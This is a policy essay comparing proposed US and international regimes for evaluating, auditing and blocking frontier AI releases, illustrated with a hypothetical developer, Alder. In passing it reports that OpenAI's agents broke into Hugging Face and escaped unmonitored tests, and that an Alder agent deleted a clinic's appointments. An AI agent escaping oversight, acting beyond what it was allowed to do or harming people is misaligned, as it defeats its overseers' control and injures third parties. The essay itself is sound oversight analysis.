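Anthropic and OpenAI published plans in June 2026 under which the government would do more of the work than it would under an industry-funded regulator. Both companies want Congress to require outside evaluation, but they disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a release. An older proposal would have competing private firms do the checking, and Canada wants an international board. The White House has so far chosen a pledge without penalties.

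### Certification on the model of aviation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to ask lawmakers mainly for transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have settled the matter. He now wants developers to put frontier models through testing and audits, as aircraft makers do with planes, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail.

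Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Alder's model Rowan, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations, is above the training threshold. If Alder also meets the revenue or spending threshold, it would have to test Rowan for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would have to publish the results and report every six months on the risks of all its models, including any much riskier ones that it uses only internally.

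Alder also has to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator sees the unredacted reports, gets access to Alder's most capable models and publishes a review that says whether it agrees with Alder about the risks. Under one of the designs that Anthropic offers, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

- Alder has not completed or published a required report or evaluation
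- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- Alder or the evaluator found that the models, even with their safeguards, pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm"

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until Alder corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency. It might have to ask a court for each remedy, and it might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second limit, officials who thought Rowan was dangerous could do little if Alder and a properly qualified evaluator both disagreed.

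The comparison with aviation is therefore rather loose. In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Anthropic's framework doesn't require Alder to wait for the evaluator's review or an official's signature before it releases Rowan. The agency's power is closer to the power to ground aircraft already in service. Amodei's essay seems to go further, since he writes about mandatory testing and blocking a release, but he doesn't say whether a government agency or private bodies authorised by the government would run the tests.

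Aviation regulators also have known failure rates to work with. US guidance accepts a failure that would destroy an airliner only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate this by flying the plane. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, a common statistical rule says, with 95% confidence, that its true failure rate per hour is below

3 / n

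Reaching one in a billion would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years. Engineers measure the parts instead. If two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and one failure doesn't make the other more likely, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10

Language models can't be divided into components with known failure rates. Unlike the weather that stresses an aircraft wing, people deliberately search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Rowan completed 46 of 100 practice break-ins, but nobody can convert that score into the odds that a hospital loses its network without knowing how many criminals will try, how often the safeguards will stop them and how many would have succeeded without Rowan. Instead of a failure rate, Anthropic uses the phrase "significant risk". It attaches no number to the phrase, and the people who write the reports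 judge whether it applies.

This is the main objection to certifying models now, and Anthropic partly concedes it, acknowledging that a mature set of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. It says governments could begin with a lighter version and tighten it later. Amodei adds that rigid lists of requirements can go badly wrong, because unimportant items can take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, a pattern he says Anthropic has seen in its own voluntary policy. Starting light makes sense for the reports and reviews, which produce useful information even while the science is poor. It is less convincing for the power to block, because a judge would have to decide what "significant" means with no numerical threshold or precedent.

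Officials could also use such a power to favour one company over another. Anthropic's proposal would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and would give developers a fast appeal to the courts. Such rules would prevent actions like the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's best models that same month without any published standard.

The EU's AI Office is the existing body most like the agency Anthropic proposes. However, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can act on its own findings, and the proposed agency might not be able to.

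### An enlarged CAISI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes turning CAISI, which now tests models by agreement, into a permanent agency established by statute, with better pay for technical staff and access to classified computers. Once CAISI has enough expertise, Congress would require developers to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could only recommend changes, so the developer would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to publish the findings and its response.

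Large developers would also pay for two kinds of outside review. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company follows its safety plan and the law, much as auditors do for ISO/IEC 42001. Assessors certified by CAISI would also conduct periodic technical assessments. They would look first at recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI, and at powerful models that a company uses internally.

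OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* lists independent audits among the core elements on which California, New York and Illinois have aligned. But California's SB 53 doesn't require them, so a compulsory yearly audit would be a new requirement there.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Independent evaluator, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically |
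| Who can stop a release | An agency, possibly only through a court | Only the developer |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | No deadline given; incidents "involving deployed models" |
| State laws on frontier risks | Remain unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest measures | Federal law replaces them |

OpenAI's blueprint proposed limiting incident reports to deployed models. Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The blueprint would not have required it to report what its unreleased research model did there. Anthropic's proposal would cover internal models, but it borrows most of California's definition of an incident, and it is unclear whether the break-in meets that definition.

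The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a provision-by-provision critique of OpenAI's blueprint, finds that the blueprint explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how risk would be measured, where the thresholds would lie or who the assessors would be. Congress could pass the law and override state rules years before CAISI, with its current funding of $10 million a year, is ready to test every frontier model.

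OpenAI argues that an agency given every duty at once would fail, so Congress should add duties as CAISI gains staff and money. Expanding CAISI gradually is sensible, but it doesn't justify removing the state laws first. Congress could keep those laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

A second weakness is that the developer may release the model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. Suppose the law allowed 60 days, each evaluation took 30, and CAISI had the staff for two at once. If five developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI could finish only four evaluations in time, and the fifth developer could release its model untested. OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because a slow agency could otherwise block products without deciding anything. But the rule would also let a White House that disliked testing avoid it by understaffing CAISI.

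A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but not much more independent, because its director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official, whom the president can dismiss.

In a later statement, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do. It also wrote that developers should meet certain safety bars even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. In it, OpenAI still recommends the June blueprint, under which each company would decide for itself whether a model was safe enough to release.

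### Competing private verifiers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certification would protect developers from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models.

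If Alder were certified, a patient could not sue it over the break-in that criminals carried out with Rowan, because the criminals misused the model. The patient who missed dialysis when Alder's agent deleted the clinic's appointments could still sue, because nobody misused the agent. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would also remain.

The private bodies would certify companies rather than individual models. Ball points out that developers change their models almost weekly, and that thresholds written for one kind of model can miss the next. Many thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which got much of their ability from a later stage of training. A certificate issued for Rowan in May might no longer describe the product by August, but Alder's security practices and testing methods would probably last longer.

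Ball wants the government to authorise several verifiers so that they compete on cost, methods and standards. Consider two invented ones. Kestrel charges $4 million and takes ten weeks, while Plover charges $2 million and takes three. Each week of waiting costs Alder $1 million, and both certificates bring the same legal protection. In millions of dollars, Alder's costs are:

- Kestrel: 4 + 10 = 14
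- Plover: 2 + 3 = 5

Alder chooses Plover. Alder saves the same $9 million whether Plover is faster because it has automated its tests or because it skips the practice break-ins. In the first case, competition has worked as intended, and Kestrel will have to catch up. In the second, Kestrel will have to start skipping the break-ins too or lose its customers.

Companies sometimes pay extra for a strict auditor, usually because someone else trusts the result. An insurer that covered Alder against claims over misuse would want to know whether Plover had run the break-in tests, and might charge more if it hadn't. But Ball's scheme abolishes most of those claims for certified developers, so the insurer would have much less reason to care about the tests. Hospitals and banks that buy Alder's products might still prefer a strict verifier, though they care more about their own losses than about what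 criminals do to other people with the same model.

The government could restore some of the pressure. If it withdrew Plover's authorisation, every developer that Plover had certified could lose its protection. Suppose Alder values the protection at $100 million and thinks the probability of losing it this way is p. The cost of choosing Plover is then, in millions,

5 + 100p

which exceeds Kestrel's 14 once p is above 9%. If officials caught lax verifiers only one time in twenty, Alder would stay with Plover. Catching them more often takes government staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, and private verification was supposed to reduce the need for such people.

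Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom" among verifiers. He also notes that because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that finds every verifier too demanding can stay out and risk lawsuits, as it does now. That limits how strict the verifiers can be. Anthropic calls the race to the bottom "evaluator shopping" and would address it by having agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random. Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would also remove most of the competition that Ball values.

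The firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 are the nearest existing equivalent to Ball's verifiers. When these firms certify a company carelessly, they mostly mislead buyers, but a careless verifier under Ball's scheme would also take away an injured person's right to sue.

California considered a similar bill, SB 813, in 2025. As first introduced, it would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. It stalled in the state senate that year. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law, while those that would have regulated most heavily failed.

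### A Technology Stability Board

A certificate issued in one country is of limited use when people can access the model from anywhere. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Hemmadi (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set common standards, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

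Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It has no treaty basis and cannot punish anyone. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. Its members also review one another's progress, so a country that ignores an agreed rule has to explain itself to its peers.

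By September, Carney was talking to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). Canada does not appear to have published a charter or a list of powers for the board, so any account of what it would copy from the FSB is mostly inference. Carney proposed methods for monitoring AI and sharing the lessons of AI incidents at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to an AFP report cited in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). These proposals are the best clue to the board's design, and both would fit a body that coordinates national authorities and has no inspectors of its own.

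The idea has several supporters, but few have committed to details. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Minister says he’s working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. The policy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who urged the EU to start fining developers also asked it to back Canada's board. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, which is a related aim but not an endorsement of this board. On 3 December, Solomon said that countries needed to set up something very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

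The United States is the largest obstacle to an international board. Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement at the UN in September, while the US was rejecting any push for regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, so the board would have few to supervise without US participation.

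Supporters also disagree about whether to include China. Amodei wants a coalition that starts with democracies, shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, but is open to other countries that meet its standards. Carney raised the subject with President Xi Jinping in November. The two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation, but the Canadian account gives no mechanism or timetable. The FSB includes China, and a body meant to collect reports of every serious incident would need China to take part because it produces the best open-weight models. But American officials may be less willing to share what they know about hacking if Chinese officials are present.

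Even if every country joined a Technology Stability Board, most would have no regulator to enforce its rules. FSB members already have bank regulators who can enforce the rules the FSB agrees on, but only the EU has an equivalent for frontier AI. A board founded now would mostly bring together testing institutes that depend on developers' consent, as the existing international network of such institutes does.

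An international board could still help with incidents, where speed matters more than legal power. An agreed channel for early warnings, such as the warning OpenAI could have given in late May, would not need a treaty, though some government would have to require companies to use it.

### A pledge with four layers of checks

The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is modeled on corporate finance. Someone in the company checks that its internal controls work, an outside auditor examines the controls and the internal checks, and a committee of the board of directors reads the auditor's reports.

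At Alder, one control might be a rule against running hacking tests on computers connected to the internet. Every week, a separate team would try to reach the internet from the test machines. Once a year, the auditor would check a sample of the team's records, perhaps repeat the attempt, and tell the directors what it found. Each layer exists because people in the layer below may be careless or have a reason to hide something.

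The second layer might have caught the problem at OpenAI, which had suitable monitoring but did not run it on the tests its agents escaped from. A team responsible for listing every test and confirming that it was monitored would have had a good chance of noticing the omission.

In finance, however, the law supports each layer. Since 2002, managers of companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to assess their controls over financial reporting, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. A public board also inspects the auditors. The AI accord has neither penalties nor inspectors. Each company writes its own controls, so an auditor could give a good report to a company that carefully followed weak rules. The accord resembles NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in this respect, but adds an auditor.

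The administration reportedly also planned a ten-person board. Its value would depend on whether it could read the auditors' reports, which under the accord go to each company's own directors. Without them, an outside board would know little more than the public. If it could compare the reports from all six companies, it might notice that one company's auditor never finds any problems.

On the day the pledge was signed, senators reportedly blocked a bill that would have made model review mandatory.

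### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They won partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys that Uuk mentions. Bills that the old Congress did not pass lapse with it, so sponsors of bills for mandatory review or a permanent CAISI will have to reintroduce them.

Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so any law the new Congress passes will need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. His administration has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, so Democrats could accept limits on those laws in return for compulsory testing or audits.

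OpenAI has already described most of the terms of such a bargain. Anthropic would accept it only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own strongest proposals, and would still limit the override to matters such as testing for catastrophic risk. The states' experience suggests that audits and incident reports are more likely to be adopted than a power to block releases. The accord may help, because six companies will have hired auditors by the time committees start work and will find it hard to argue that an audit is impossible.

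Codifying the accord as it stands would make the audits compulsory but leave open what the auditors should measure. To settle that, Congress would have to pay for someone to write the tests. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it would need several times its current budget.
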